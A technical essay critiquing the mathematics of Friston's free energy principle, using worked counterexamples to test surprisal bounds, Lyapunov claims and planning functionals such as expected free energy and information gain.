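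Friston treats a halt in the growth of information length as equivalent to zero divergence. This is right if the density has stopped changing and the steady state is unique, but a density that is changing very slowly may still be far from the steady state. Suppose a cell switches between feeding and dormancy at a rate of 0.001 per hour in each direction, and the forecast currently gives feeding a probability of 0.9. Ignoring the water, the information length grows by only 0.0027 per hour, but the forecast is still 0.368 nats from the steady state, with 0.93 units of length remaining. If the cell switched a thousand times faster, the forecast would converge a thousand times sooner, but the remaining length would be the same. Friston tends to associate long information lengths with long critical times, but in this example the two are independent.

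Once the forecast and the steady state agree exactly, the next step of his proof is sound. The average difference between G(y) and predictive surprisal is then zero. This average is a KL divergence, which is zero only if the densities are identical, so the zero cannot result from positive and negative differences cancelling. G(y) therefore equals the predictive surprisal for every y (apart from states of probability zero).

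Approximate convergence does not guarantee that G(y) is an upper bound on surprisal for every state y. When the process that started at x = 3 has run for three units of time, the divergence is only 0.01 nats. But at the unlikely state y = −5, G is 13.42 nats and the predictive surprisal is 14.21, so the bound fails by 0.79 nats. A small divergence does ensure that large failures are improbable under the forecast.

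### From particular states to autonomous states

The last step of the proof removes the sensory states. Friston averages G(y) over the forecast for s, with α held fixed, and calls the result G(α). He then states that G(α) is at least the predictive surprisal of α, "by Jensen's inequality". After convergence, the product rule gives the exact relation:

G(α) = −ln q_t(α) + entropy of q_t(s | α)

The bound therefore holds if the entropy of the sensory states, given α, is not negative, and the entropy of discrete states is never negative. Suppose a bacterium's receptor is occupied 80% of the time, whatever its autonomous states are. The receptor's entropy is 0.50 nats, so G(α) exceeds the surprisal of α by 0.50 nats even at the steady state. For discrete states, the bound is exact only if α completely determines the sensory states.

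For discrete states, the bound on *steady-state* surprisal also holds without convergence. G(y) is always at least −ln p*(s, α), and the probability of s and α together cannot exceed the probability of α alone. G(α) is therefore at least −ln p*(α), even before the critical time.

The bound can fail for continuous states, because the entropy of a narrow density is negative. Suppose the sensory state, given α, is normally distributed with variance 0.01. Its entropy is ½ ln(2πe × 0.01) = −0.88 nats, so G(α) is 0.88 nats below the surprisal of α. The stated bound fails by this amount for every α, even though the system is exactly at its steady state. If α is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, then at α = 0 its surprisal is 0.92 nats and G(α) is 0.04 nats.

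Jensen's inequality does not close the gap. Applied to this average, it gives

G(α) ≥ −ln q_t(α) − ln ∫ q_t(s | α)² ds

For discrete states, the integral becomes a sum of squared probabilities, which is at most 1, so dropping the last term leaves a valid bound. For a density, the integral can exceed 1. It is 2.82 in this example, so Jensen's inequality guarantees only that G(α) is at most 1.04 nats below the surprisal.

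Whether the bound holds can depend on the choice of units. If the variance of 0.01 is in square centimetres, it equals 1 mm². In millimetres, the entropy is therefore +1.42 nats, and the bound holds. A density is a probability per unit of length, so measuring s in millimetres instead of centimetres divides its density by 10 and adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats to its surprisal. G(α) contains the density of s, so it also rises by 2.30 nats, while the surprisal of α stays the same.

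KL divergences avoid this problem because they depend on the ratio of two densities over the same variables, and a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor. The information that a system's past gives about its future is also an average log ratio, and *Predictive information in a nonequilibrium critical model* (2012) uses the same invariance to replace one variable with a more convenient one. The average bound on y also holds under a change of units for y, because the change shifts G and the entropy of q_t(y) by the same amount.

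Elsewhere in the monograph, Friston notes that the entropy of a particle's states is defined only up to an additive constant, and he gives this as a reason to prefer information length. The corollary nevertheless compares two quantities whose constants differ. The same problem affects a later restatement, in which G(α) is an upper bound on the steady-state surprisal of the final autonomous state minus that of the initial one. This difference does not depend on the choice of units, but G(α) does, so changing the units can make the inequality true or false.

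The bound can be repaired by treating the sensory states as unknown, along with the external states:

G(α) − entropy of q_t(s | α) = −ln p*(α) + KL(q_t(e, s | α) ‖ p*(e, s | α))

The left-hand side is then an upper bound on the steady-state surprisal of each autonomous state. This holds at all times, for both discrete and continuous states, and in any units. The bound is exact at the steady state, where the left-hand side in the example is 0.04 + 0.88 = 0.92 nats.

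### Averages over policies

Two later papers apply a related argument to policies. Both use Gibbs energy, which is risk plus β times ambiguity. Here β is the uncertainty about the policy divided by the uncertainty about the outcome, both given the final state. When β is 1, Gibbs energy equals the policy's expected free energy. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) shows that if the surprisal of every policy equals its Gibbs energy, the distribution of final states reaches its target and no longer depends on the initial observations. It describes Friston's 2019 argument as the reverse, since he assumed the steady state and then characterised the behaviour that goes with it.

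*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) proves a version that is explicitly about averages:

average Gibbs energy = average surprisal of policies + KL(predicted final states ‖ steady state)

The two averages are equal if and only if the final states have reached the steady-state distribution. Even then, Gibbs energy and surprisal can differ for individual policies. Suppose an agent follows policy A with probability 0.2 and policy B with probability 0.8. A always leads to the first of two final states, and B leads there with probability 0.375. The two states are therefore equally likely overall, as they are at the steady state. Suppose they are also equally ambiguous. A then has a Gibbs energy of 1.03 nats and a surprisal of 1.61 nats, while B has 0.37 and 0.22. Both quantities average 0.50 nats, but A's Gibbs energy is below its surprisal, so it is not an upper bound for that policy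 even at the steady state.

### The 2019 and 2021 statements

Friston's corollary and the version by Millidge and colleagues therefore make different claims, although both concern predictive surprisal and start from the KL divergence between q_t(e, y) and p*(e, y).

| | Friston, 2019 | Millidge and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What G bounds | the surprisal of a single future autonomous state | the expected surprisal of the future particular states |
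| When | after the forecast converges | at any time |
| Extra condition | the entropy of s given α must not be negative | none |
| Gap at the steady state | the entropy of s given α | zero |

The 2021 version covers the approach to the steady state because it does not include the claim about single states. Read literally, with y held fixed, the walkthrough's inequality would mean that G(y) is at least the predictive surprisal of each state at any time. The dormant cell and the bell-curve example are both counterexamples to that claim.

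## Does a self-organising system minimise expected free energy?

The bound holds at each moment separately, but Millidge and colleagues also argue that we can interpret a system approaching a steady state as approximately minimising G over time, and that G is "necessarily a Lyapunov function" of such a system. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as the system evolves and is lowest at the steady state. The interpretation is defensible in a weak form. The Lyapunov claim is false for G, although it is true for the KL divergence that forms part of G.

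### From a bound to a descent

Millidge and colleagues describe the flow of active states at the steady state as a descent on variational free energy. Only the inaccuracy term depends on the active states, so action makes the system's implicit guess about its environment more accurate. They introduce the expected free energy, G, to give a similar description of active states in a system that has not yet reached the steady state.

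The argument begins with the flow of the autonomous states α. The flow formula for the whole system involves the joint density p*(e, y), but a result that Friston calls the marginal flow lemma removes the external states:

f_α = (Γ − Q) ∇_α ln p*(y)

Here Γ and Q are the blocks of the two matrices that concern α alone. External states do not act directly on autonomous states, so the flow of α is the same for every e, and averaging over e under p*(e | y) leaves it unchanged. The log density ln p*(e, y) is the sum of ln p*(y) and ln p*(e | y). The gradient of the second term averages to zero because the probabilities in p*(e | y) sum to 1 for every α, so only the gradient of ln p*(y) remains. The formula omits any circulating flow that couples α to the sensory states.

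Apart from circulation, autonomous states flow towards lower steady-state surprisal. This holds even when the system is far from settled, because the flow depends only on the system's current state.

The next step uses G(y), the expected free energy of a single particular state, which exceeds the steady-state surprisal by the conditional divergence and meets it at the steady state. If the divergence is small, G(y) can stand in for the surprisal, and the flow becomes

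f_α ≈ −(Γ − Q) ∇_α G(y)

Millidge and colleagues do not write this equation out, but they say the logic is directly analogous to their approximate Bayesian inference lemma, which makes the same substitution with variational free energy, F. In that lemma, the flow of autonomous states is a descent on F if the guess q(e) about the environment is exact, and they call it an approximate descent if the guess is only close.

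The analogy is weaker than it looks. Millidge and colleagues attribute any mismatch in the lemma to the modeller's imperfect understanding of the system, and a better guess would reduce it. G involves no such guess, so the approximation improves only as the system approaches its steady state.

The argument also has to use G(y), because the average G is one number for the whole forecast and so has no slope for a state to follow. It must use the bound on steady-state surprisal, not the one on predictive surprisal, because the flow descends steady-state surprisal.

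A more serious difficulty is that two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. Suppose the surprisal is ½y² plus a constant, and a bound exceeds it by 0.01 × (1 + sin 100y). The bound is never more than 0.02 nats too high, but the slope of the extra term varies between −1 and 1, while the slope of the surprisal at y = 0.47 is only 0.47. At that point the bound slopes down away from zero, so a system that moves towards zero is climbing it. The example is contrived, but it shows that a small gap does not guarantee similar slopes. Conversely, a large gap is harmless if it is the same for every y, because a constant does not affect the slope.

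The difficulty disappears at the steady state, where the divergence is zero for every y and its slope is therefore also zero. Shortly before the steady state, the slopes will be close if q_t(e | y) approaches its limit smoothly, but this is an extra condition that does not follow from the inequality.

The argument also does not single out G, because it relies only on G(y) being an upper bound on the surprisal and equalling it at the steady state. The surprisal plus twice the divergence, or plus the square of the divergence, has the same two properties, so the flow "approximately minimises" that function as well. The flow descends the surprisal itself without approximation. The reason to prefer G must therefore be some other property, such as its split into risk and ambiguity.

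### The likeliest path

Friston reaches a similar conclusion by considering whole paths. The likeliest path is the one with the lowest action, or improbability. For a one-dimensional system he writes the action as the sum of three terms:

- a kinetic term, which is large for fast motion
- half the change in steady-state surprisal between the start of the path and its end
- a term that depends on the slope and curvature of the surprisal along the way

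He keeps only the change in surprisal, which depends only on the path's endpoints. He then replaces the surprisal of the final autonomous state with its upper bound, G(α), and concludes that the most likely path approximately minimises G(α).

The process dx/dt = −x + ω, with Γ = 1, shows how good the approximation is. The most likely path from x = 3 is the one without noise, which reaches 1.82 after half a unit of time. The three terms for this path are 0.71, −1.42 and 0.71 nats, leaving out a constant shared by all paths. The two terms that Friston drops are together as large as the one he keeps. Minimising the kept term alone would send the path to x = 0, the most probable state in the long run, however little time it has. Arriving at 0 after half a unit of time is only about 7% as likely as arriving at 1.82.

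After three units of time, the most likely path ends at 0.15, and arriving at 0 is 99% as likely. Friston relies on his result for times after the critical time, when the system's state no longer depends on where it started, and the approximation is good at those times. The result is of little use for describing how the system gets to that point.

Replacing the surprisal with an upper bound can also change which state has the lowest value. After convergence, G(α) is the surprisal of α plus the entropy of the sensory states given α. Suppose a system spends 60% of its time in one autonomous state, where its sensor is equally likely to read high or low, and 40% in another, where the sensor always reads low. The surprisals of the two states are 0.51 and 0.92 nats, respectively, while their values of G(α) are 1.20 and 0.92 nats. The second state therefore has the lower G, even though it is less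 likely.

Friston cautiously concludes that self-organising particles "will appear to minimise expected free energy", and that their behaviour looks as if internal states were guiding active ones. But he presents this as equivalent to its converse, that a particle which actively minimises expected free energy will organise itself, although neither statement implies the other.

### The divergence always falls

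Millidge and colleagues give a brief reason for calling G a Lyapunov function: it quantifies the discrepancy between the current forecast and the steady state. But the quantity that does this is the joint divergence, which is G minus the entropy of q_t(y). Write D for it:

D = KL(q_t(e, y) ‖ p*(e, y))

The Fokker-Planck equation shows that D never increases. Let x stand for e and y together, and put the flow formula into the probability flux:

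J = −Γ q_t ∇ ln(q_t/p*) − q_t Q ∇ ln p*

The first part carries probability from places where the forecast is too high, relative to the steady state, to places where it is too low. The second part circulates. Since ∂q_t/∂t = −∇·J, differentiating D and integrating by parts gives

dD/dt = ∫ J · ∇ ln(q_t/p*) dx

The circulating part of J contributes nothing. Its contribution is −∫ (Q∇p*) · ∇(q_t/p*) dx, and a second integration by parts turns this into an integral that contains ∇·(Q∇p*). That factor is zero everywhere, because the circulating flow leaves p* unchanged. What remains is

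dD/dt = −Γ × average under q_t of |∇ ln(q_t/p*)|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so D never increases. It stays constant only when q_t/p* is the same everywhere, which means the two densities are equal. The average on the right is called the relative Fisher information.

These are standard results. *Large-time behavior in non-symmetric Fokker-Planck equations* (2015) proves that D is a Lyapunov function whether or not there is circulation. If two systems have the same density at some moment and differ only in their circulating flow, D falls at the same rate in both at that moment. *Large Deviations of Irreversible Processes* (2021) shows that D falls exponentially under fairly general conditions, provided that it is finite initially. For the process that starts at a known x = 3, D is infinite at time 0 but finite at all later times. It is 1.70 nats at time 0.5. The exponential law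 for this process then allows at most 0.63 nats at time 1, and the actual value is 0.61.

Circulation can still change how soon a system settles, because it changes which densities the system passes through. Take two independent variables with long-run variances of 1 and 4, and let Γ = 1. Without circulation, D eventually shrinks by a factor of e every 2 units of time, because the variable with the larger variance settles more slowly. With entries of 2 and −2 in Q, the same reduction takes about 0.8 units, because circulation keeps turning displacements in the slow direction into ones in the fast direction. Millidge and colleagues compare this to stirring coffee to help the cream spread, and they note that designers of sampling algorithms exploit the effect.

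Without circulation, a settling system minimises D in an exact sense. As *Large Deviations of Irreversible Processes* recounts, Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto showed in 1998 that the density of such a system moves in the direction of steepest descent of D. Steepness is measured using a distance between densities that depends on how far one must move probability to turn one into the other. However, this theorem concerns D and the density as a whole.

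### The second law for steady states

The fall of D corresponds to part of the second law of thermodynamics. *The Three Faces of the Second Law* (2010) splits a system's total entropy production into two non-negative parts. The non-adiabatic part comes from the system's relaxation towards its steady state, and the adiabatic part comes from the circulation that keeps the system out of equilibrium. According to *Emergent second law for non-equilibrium steady states* (2021), a reduction in D produces exactly the non-adiabatic part, provided the steady state itself does not change. The adiabatic part corresponds to "housekeeping heat", the heat a system must keep giving off to maintain its steady state.

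The two parts can differ greatly. In the earlier example with a round bell-shaped density and entries of 2 and −2 in Q, the adiabatic part is 8 nats per unit of time at the steady state, while D stays at zero. *Nonconvexity of the relative entropy for Markov dynamics* (2013) therefore calls the rate of change of D an unsatisfactory measure of entropy production in general, even though D is a proper Lyapunov function. A falling D shows that a system is approaching its steady state, but it doesn't measure how much entropy the system must produce to stay there.

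The entropy of a density follows no such law. *Remarkable evolutionary laws of absolute and relative entropies with dynamical systems* (2010) finds that noise always increases entropy if the deterministic flow preserves volume. Flow towards a steady state usually compresses volume. In the process dx/dt = −x + ω, noise spreads the density while drift squeezes it, and the entropy rises only if the variance is below its long-run value of 1. A forecast from a known starting point begins below that value, so its entropy grows throughout, and this growth can increase G.

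### When G rises

With no external states, G is the average steady-state surprisal. For the one-dimensional process that starts at a known point m, the forecast has mean m e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t), so

G = 1.419 + ½(m² − 1) e^(−2t)

The constant 1.419 is the entropy of the steady state, ½ ln(2πe). G falls towards this value if m = 3, stays constant if m = 1, and rises if m = 0.

| Start | G at time 0 | G at time 0.5 | Entropy at time 0.5 | D at time 0.5 | G in the long run |
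|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 5.419 | 2.890 | 1.190 | 1.701 | 1.419 |
| m = 1 | 1.419 | 1.419 | 1.190 | 0.229 | 1.419 |
| m = 0 | 0.919 | 1.235 | 1.190 | 0.045 | 1.419 |

In each row, G is the sum of the entropy and D. The entropy does not depend on m, and at time 0.5 it grows by 0.58 nats per unit of time. From m = 0, D falls by only 0.21, so G rises by 0.37. From m = 3, D falls by 3.53, so G falls by 2.94.

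This is a counterexample to the Lyapunov claim. There is no environment, so G(y) equals the surprisal and the drift is an exact descent on it. G still rises, even though the approximation in the earlier argument is exact here.

The reason is noise. For any system without external states, the average surprisal S = −ln p*(x) changes at the rate

dG/dt = −Γ⟨|∇S|²⟩ + Γ⟨∇²S⟩

The first term comes from drift and is never positive. The second comes from noise and is positive on average wherever the surprisal curves upwards, as it does around a peak of p*. Surprisal is at a minimum at the peak, so a small random displacement from there can only raise it. In the example, the two terms are −⟨x²⟩ and +1. At m = 3, drift lowers the surprisal by 9 nats per unit of time and noise raises it by 1. At m = 0, there is no drift at first, so only noise changes the surprisal.

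At the steady state the two terms cancel, because drift removes 1 nat of surprisal per unit of time and noise adds 1 nat. The average surprisal of a settled system therefore stays constant, even though drift points towards lower surprisal at every state except the one where surprisal is lowest.

Friston had made a narrower claim in his monograph, that particular free energy is a Lyapunov function for the *expected* flow of autonomous states, meaning the path they take when the noise has its most likely value, zero. This is correct when the sensory states are held fixed, because the flow then either decreases particular free energy or leaves it unchanged. The claim does not carry over to G, which is an average over noisy paths.

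### Typical and surprising starts

If an observer knows a system's initial particular state y₀, and the external states start with their usual density given y₀, then G begins at the steady-state surprisal of y₀ and ends at the entropy of p*(y), which is the average surprisal. Over the whole approach to steady state, G therefore falls if y₀ is more surprising than average and rises if it is less surprising.

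The bacterium's receptor is bound 80% of the time in the long run. G falls from 1.61 to 0.50 nats if the receptor starts free, and rises from 0.22 to 0.50 if it starts bound. G therefore rises in 80% of forecasts made at random moments once the receptor has settled. For the one-dimensional process, G rises in 68% of such forecasts, which is the probability that x lies within one standard deviation of its mean.

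Averaged over starting points drawn from the steady state, G ends at the value it started from. Falls from rare, surprising states exactly balance rises from common ones. This is regression towards the mean, which occurs in any stationary process, whether or not the system does anything like minimisation. If there are no external states, the average stays constant throughout. If there are, it can rise before returning to its starting value, because the conditional divergence starts and ends at zero but can be positive in between.

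From a single starting point, G need not move in one direction either. If the water has its usual relation to a feeding cell, the cell that an observer saw feeding starts with a G of 0.693 nats. G rises to 0.717 in the forecast for time t and returns to 0.693 at the steady state, while D falls from 0.693 to 0.392 and then to zero.

G also fails the other half of the definition, because it need not be lowest at the steady state. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) explains why a free energy usually contains an entropy term. Minimising average energy alone puts all the probability on the state with the least energy, while maximising entropy alone spreads it evenly across states. Minimising average energy minus entropy gives a compromise, the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

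If the energy is −ln p* and energy and entropy have equal weight, energy minus entropy equals D, which is lowest at the steady state p*. With no external states, G is the energy alone. Its minimum in the one-dimensional example is 0.919 nats, reached only if the system is certain to be at x = 0, where noise prevents it from staying. With external states, G also subtracts the entropy of the environment given the system, but not the entropy of the system's own states. Its minimum is therefore a forecast in which the system occupies its single most probable state and the environment has its usual relation to that state. This matters when designing dynamics by minimising G.

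The problem does not appear in the cell example because feeding and dormancy are equally probable in the long run. No state is less surprising than the average, so no forecast can have a lower G than the steady state.

### Simulations with circulating flow

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* simulates systems that return to a steady state after a disturbance. The simulations track variational free energy instead of G, but the results are relevant to the same question. One system was a multidimensional Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with two external, two blanket and two internal variables. Each run began with an improbable blanket state, and the other variables started from the steady-state density given that blanket state. Free energy sometimes rose in single runs, but it fell steadily when averaged over multiple runs, with the internal variables replaced by their expected values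 given the blanket.

Another system had two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables, and began with an improbable sensory state. This time the average free energy did not fall monotonically. The paper's explanation is that circulating flow can temporarily outweigh dissipative flow. Circulation follows the contours of the steady-state density for the whole system, and these generally differ from the contours of the free energy, which involves only some of the variables. Without noise or dissipation, free energy would oscillate for ever. The paper sums up the results as a "nearly monotonic decrease" and attributes it simply to free energy being low where the steady-state density is high.

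A system of two variables reproduces the effect. Let an external state e and a sensory state y push on each other:

de/dt = −e + πy + noise

dy/dt = −y − πe + noise

With Γ = 1, e and y are independent at steady state, and each is Gaussian with variance 1. One full circulation takes two units of time. Suppose y starts at a known value and e starts with its steady-state density.

| Time | D, from y = 3 | Average surprisal of y, from y = 3 | G, from y = 3 | G, from y = 1 |
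|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 5.42 | 5.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.42 | 3.12 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.42 | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.42 |

Starting from y = 3, the average surprisal drops to its long-run value by time 0.5 and then rises again. By time 0.5, a quarter turn has moved the whole displacement from the system into the environment. y alone then has exactly its steady-state density, and an observer who watched only y would conclude that the system had settled. By time 1 the displacement has returned to the system, smaller and with its sign reversed. The divergence for y alone rises from 0 to 0.61 nats over this interval, which is possible because only the divergence for the system and environment together is guaranteed to fall.

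In this run G does better than the average surprisal because it includes the conditional divergence, which measures the displacement while it is in the environment. But in a run starting from y = 1, G goes up and down solely because of circulation, without which it would stay at 1.42. Circulation does not affect how fast D falls at a given moment, but it can change the entropy of y by exchanging uncertainty between y and the environment.

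All the simulations in the paper also began from improbable states, so average surprisal had to fall overall. It would have risen if the same systems had started from their most probable states.

### What "approximately" has to mean

Since G can rise, the claim that systems minimise it has to describe the flow. Gottwald and Braun distinguish a process reading of such models, in which the steps of the calculation represent what an agent actually does while it reasons, from an "as if" reading, in which the calculation is only a tool for arriving at a distribution that describes the agent's behaviour. Friston and *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* both use "as if" or "appear to" at the crucial points. The mathematics supports no stronger claim, since D also falls when a drop of oil settles in water, and no one supposes that the drop calculates anything.

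Millidge and colleagues defend the free energy principle on these terms, as an interpretation of existing dynamics that makes no specific predictions about them. We must know a system's dynamics before we can write down its free energy, so we cannot use the free energy to discover how the system will behave. They argue that, for the same reason, no experiment could falsify the principle.

Supporters of the free energy principle often compare it to the principle of least action in physics. Millidge and colleagues reject the comparison because physicists who apply the principle of least action make an empirical claim that real systems are of the kind it describes. They prefer a comparison to Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity. The theorem alone yields no predictions, but physicists use it constantly. Millidge and colleagues think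 it is still unclear whether the free energy principle will prove as fruitful, and that critics can fairly ask whether it applies to brains and organisms at all.

This defence answers the complaint that G has no predictive power, but it does not address the counterexamples to the Lyapunov claim, which is a mathematical statement about how a quantity changes. Even an interpretation has to be accurate, and saying that a system minimises G is a poor description when G is rising.

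It is also unclear whose behaviour the interpretation describes. A forecast is a probability density, so G describes a collection of imagined copies of the system. Millidge and colleagues raise this problem for the free energy lemma, one version of which concerns only the average flow. That version does not interpret the behaviour of any particular system, whose actual motion can differ greatly from the average, as Aguilera and colleagues showed even for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Evolutionary theory also uses averages, very successfully, but it averages over populations of animals that exist, whereas there is usually only one of the organism whose G we are discussing.

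"Approximately" could still mean that the system's flow lowers G(y) when we hold the forecast density q_t(e | y) fixed. Without circulation, and with every particular state following its own downhill flow, this holds wherever the slope of the conditional divergence is smaller than the slope of the surprisal. This is easiest to satisfy far from the peaks of p*, where the surprisal is steep. Near a peak, the slope of the surprisal vanishes, so even a slight slope in the divergence can make the flow raise G(y). The description is therefore least secure around the states that the system occupies most often, until the system has fully settled.

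A claim of this form is more informative than "approximately minimises" with no stated tolerance, because it could be false for a given system. But checking it requires both q_t(e | y) and p*(e | y), and anyone who had derived those from the dynamics would already know how the system behaves.

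## Is this the expected free energy that planning agents minimise?

No, planning agents minimise G minus the information they expect to gain, which is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on surprisal. Researchers call both quantities "expected free energy".

### The planning functional

A planning agent has a model with hidden states h, which it cannot observe directly, and observations o, which it can. For each policy, the model predicts a joint density q(o, h). A second density, the target P(o, h), describes the outcomes the agent prefers. The agent scores the policy by

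G_plan = ⟨ln q(h) − ln P(o, h)⟩

where ⟨ ⟩ is now an average under q(o, h) for that policy. Lower scores are better. In a common version, the agent chooses a policy with probability proportional to e^(−G_plan). *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) gives a recent summary: expected free energy "augments expected information gain with costs or constraints", and planning means holding prior beliefs that favour paths on which it is low.

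To compare this with G, match the hidden states with the external states e, the observations with the particular states y, and the target with the steady-state density p*. In the new notation,

G = ⟨ln q(h | o) − ln P(o, h)⟩

G uses the forecast for the hidden state after the observation, and G_plan uses the forecast before it. Subtracting one from the other gives

G − G_plan = ⟨ln q(h | o) − ln q(h)⟩ = I(h; o)

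This is the mutual information between hidden state and observation under the forecast. The active inference literature calls it expected information gain or epistemic value. So

G_plan = G − I(h; o)

In the example of the cell and its water, G_plan can fall below the expected steady-state surprisal, which is 0.693 nats both in the forecast for time t and at the steady state. In the forecast, G is 0.717 and the mutual information is 0.016, so G_plan is 0.701, slightly above the surprisal. At the steady state, G is 0.693, exactly equal to the surprisal, but the mutual information is 0.193, so G_plan is 0.500, well below the surprisal.

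G exceeds the expected surprisal −⟨ln P(o)⟩ by the conditional divergence, so G_plan is an upper bound on that surprisal only if the divergence is at least as large as the mutual information. At the steady state the divergence is zero, so G_plan is lower than the expected surprisal whenever the system's state carries any information about its environment.

### Two lamps

Suppose an agent does not know whether a switch is on or off and considers both equally likely. It can look at one of two lamps. The first is lit exactly when the switch is on, and the second is lit at random half the time. The agent has no preference about the switch or about seeing light. Let the target for each lamp combine these even preferences with that lamp's own likelihood, P(o | h), which is the probability of each observation given the switch's state.

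For the wired lamp, the target gives probability 0.5 to each of the two possible combinations. After looking, the agent is certain of the switch's position, so G = ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. Before looking, its forecast is split evenly, so G_plan = ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0.

For the random lamp, all four combinations have probability 0.25. Looking changes nothing, and both functionals equal ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = 0.693 nats.

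G is therefore the same for the two lamps, while G_plan is lower for the wired one by 0.693 nats, the information that lamp provides. An agent that chose with probability proportional to e^(−G_plan) would look at the wired lamp two thirds of the time. The expected surprisal of the observation is 0.693 nats for both lamps, so G_plan is 0.693 nats below it for the wired lamp.

The 2021 walkthrough interprets self-organisation as minimising G, so that interpretation does not by itself imply that a settling system seeks information.

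### The free energy of the future

The usual argument for G_plan is that an agent that always minimises free energy must expect to do so in future, and so must believe that it will choose policies with low future free energy. In a 2020 paper, Millidge and colleagues objected that this argument depends on a definition of future free energy but does not include one. Their candidate definition, the free energy of the future, has the form of G.

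G_plan lacks both properties that were meant to carry over from variational free energy. It compares a prior, rather than a posterior, with the model, and when inference is accurate, meaning that P(h | o) equals q(h | o), it bounds expected surprisal from below instead of above. Minimising a lower bound can push it further from the quantity it bounds. On this account, extending variational free energy into the future does not produce the information-gain term in G_plan, which is there because it was subtracted separately.

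Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. When the target's prior over hidden states matches the forecast, they can write it as

G = ⟨−ln P(o | h)⟩ + I(h; o)

The mutual information now has a plus sign, which alone would penalise learning, but the first term, inaccuracy, also depends on how informative the observation is. For the wired lamp, inaccuracy is 0 and the mutual information is 0.693 nats. For the random lamp these figures are reversed, so the totals are equal. An appendix to the same paper gives the general reason, which is that under accurate inference the free energy of the future equals the expected surprisal of the observations. It then does not depend on what the observations reveal, so the agent is indifferent to information.

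A penalty does appear if both lamps share one target that gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so that lamp and switch should be unrelated. G for the wired lamp rises to ln 1 − ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats, while G for the random lamp stays at 0.693. This case is closer to the steady-state bound, which compares every forecast with the same p*.

### The free energy of the expected future

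The 2020 paper recommends the free energy of the expected future instead, which is the joint divergence between q(o, h) and the target. An agent that minimises it tries to make what it expects match what it wants. Under accurate inference, this functional splits into

⟨KL(q(o | h) ‖ P(o))⟩ − I(h; o)

The information gain has the same sign as in G_plan. Millidge and colleagues conclude that agents using the new functional would explore just as agents using G_plan do, and they suggest it as a replacement. They acknowledge that the first term, unlike its counterpart in G_plan, also rewards states in which observations are hard to predict, and they count this as a further incentive to explore.

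The extra incentive cancels the original one. Under the assumption that produced the split, the two terms add up to KL(q(o) ‖ P(o)), which does not involve the hidden state. The functional then measures only how much the observations the agent expects differ from those it prefers.

| Functional (nats) | Wired lamp, own likelihood | Random lamp, own likelihood | Wired lamp, shared even target | Random lamp, shared even target |
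|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future (form of G) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| G_plan | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

Only G_plan favours the wired lamp, and only when the target includes each lamp's own likelihood. With the shared even target, the other two functionals favour the random lamp, and G_plan is the same for both lamps. The sign of one term in a decomposition is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, because the other terms can depend on the same observations.

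Millidge and colleagues also point out that the free energy of the expected future becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so a single objective could serve both perception and planning. G has this property too.

They consider one defence of G_plan as a bound. An agent that seeks information will eventually learn all there is to learn, so the mutual information will fall to zero and G_plan will equal the surprisal. They accept this as a practical argument for exploring. The argument works for a fixed unknown, such as the layout of a maze, but fails for the cell because its water keeps changing, so the mutual information stays at 0.193 nats for as long as the steady state lasts.

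### Friston's information gain

Friston's 2019 monograph obtains a negative information-gain term from G itself. He considers a particle that acts on external states only through its active states, and he takes the forecast for the environment to depend only on the future autonomous state α. In symbols, q_t(e | y) = p(e | α). He then writes G(α) as the average of

−ln p*(y) − KL(p(e | s, α) ‖ p(e | α))

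The average divergence is the information that the sensory states s give about the environment when α is already known. With this formula, G(α) is at or below the expected surprisal of the particular states. But his general formula adds a divergence to that expected surprisal, so G(α) is at or above it.

Both formulas can hold only if the divergence in each is zero. Assuming that e and s are independent given α reconciles them, because the sensory states then provide no information about the environment beyond what α provides. The information gain in the new formula is therefore zero.

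Friston explains the minus sign by saying that the predictive and steady-state densities have switched places. Swapping them cannot make a KL divergence negative, however. The sign depends on which density the average uses. If the forecast for e does not depend on s, this must be true in the average as well as in the logarithm. Substituting p(e | α) in both places gives the average of

−ln p*(y) + KL(p(e | α) ‖ p(e | s, α))

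which is at or above the expected surprisal, as the general formula requires. To get Friston's version, one has to put p(e | α) in the logarithm but draw e from p(e | s, α) when averaging.

For example, a bacterium might have a fixed autonomous state. Nutrient is plentiful half the time, and the bacterium's receptor matches the nutrient level 80% of the time in the long run. If we leave out the surprisal of α, the expected surprisal is that of the receptor, 0.693 nats. The consistent substitution gives 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916 nats. Friston's formula gives 0.693 − 0.193 = 0.500 nats.

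The mixed version is a valid functional. It is G_plan with the sensory states as observations and the autonomous state as the policy, but the bound on G does not apply to it.

### From posterior to prior

According to the 2020 paper, Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis contains a related step. Parr derives the bound on predictive surprisal as the walkthrough later did, then replaces the posterior q(h | o) with the prior q(h) to obtain the same bound for G_plan. This replacement is valid if the two densities are equal, but then observing o tells the agent nothing about h, and G_plan equals G. If they differ, the bound may not hold for G_plan.

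Millidge and colleagues also tried using the prior from the start, in a proof based on Jensen's inequality. This produces a true upper bound on expected surprisal, with the same expression inside the average as G_plan. However, the average treats o and h as independent, so for the wired lamp it includes cases in which the switch is on and the lamp is dark. The target gives these cases zero probability, which makes the bound infinite. This average equals the one in G_plan only if observations and hidden states are unrelated, and an agent could then learn nothing by observing.

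The generalised free energy that Parr and Friston proposed in 2019 combines the two kinds of density in a similar way. As the 2020 paper presents it, the functional is

⟨ln q(o) + ln q(h) − ln P(o, h)⟩

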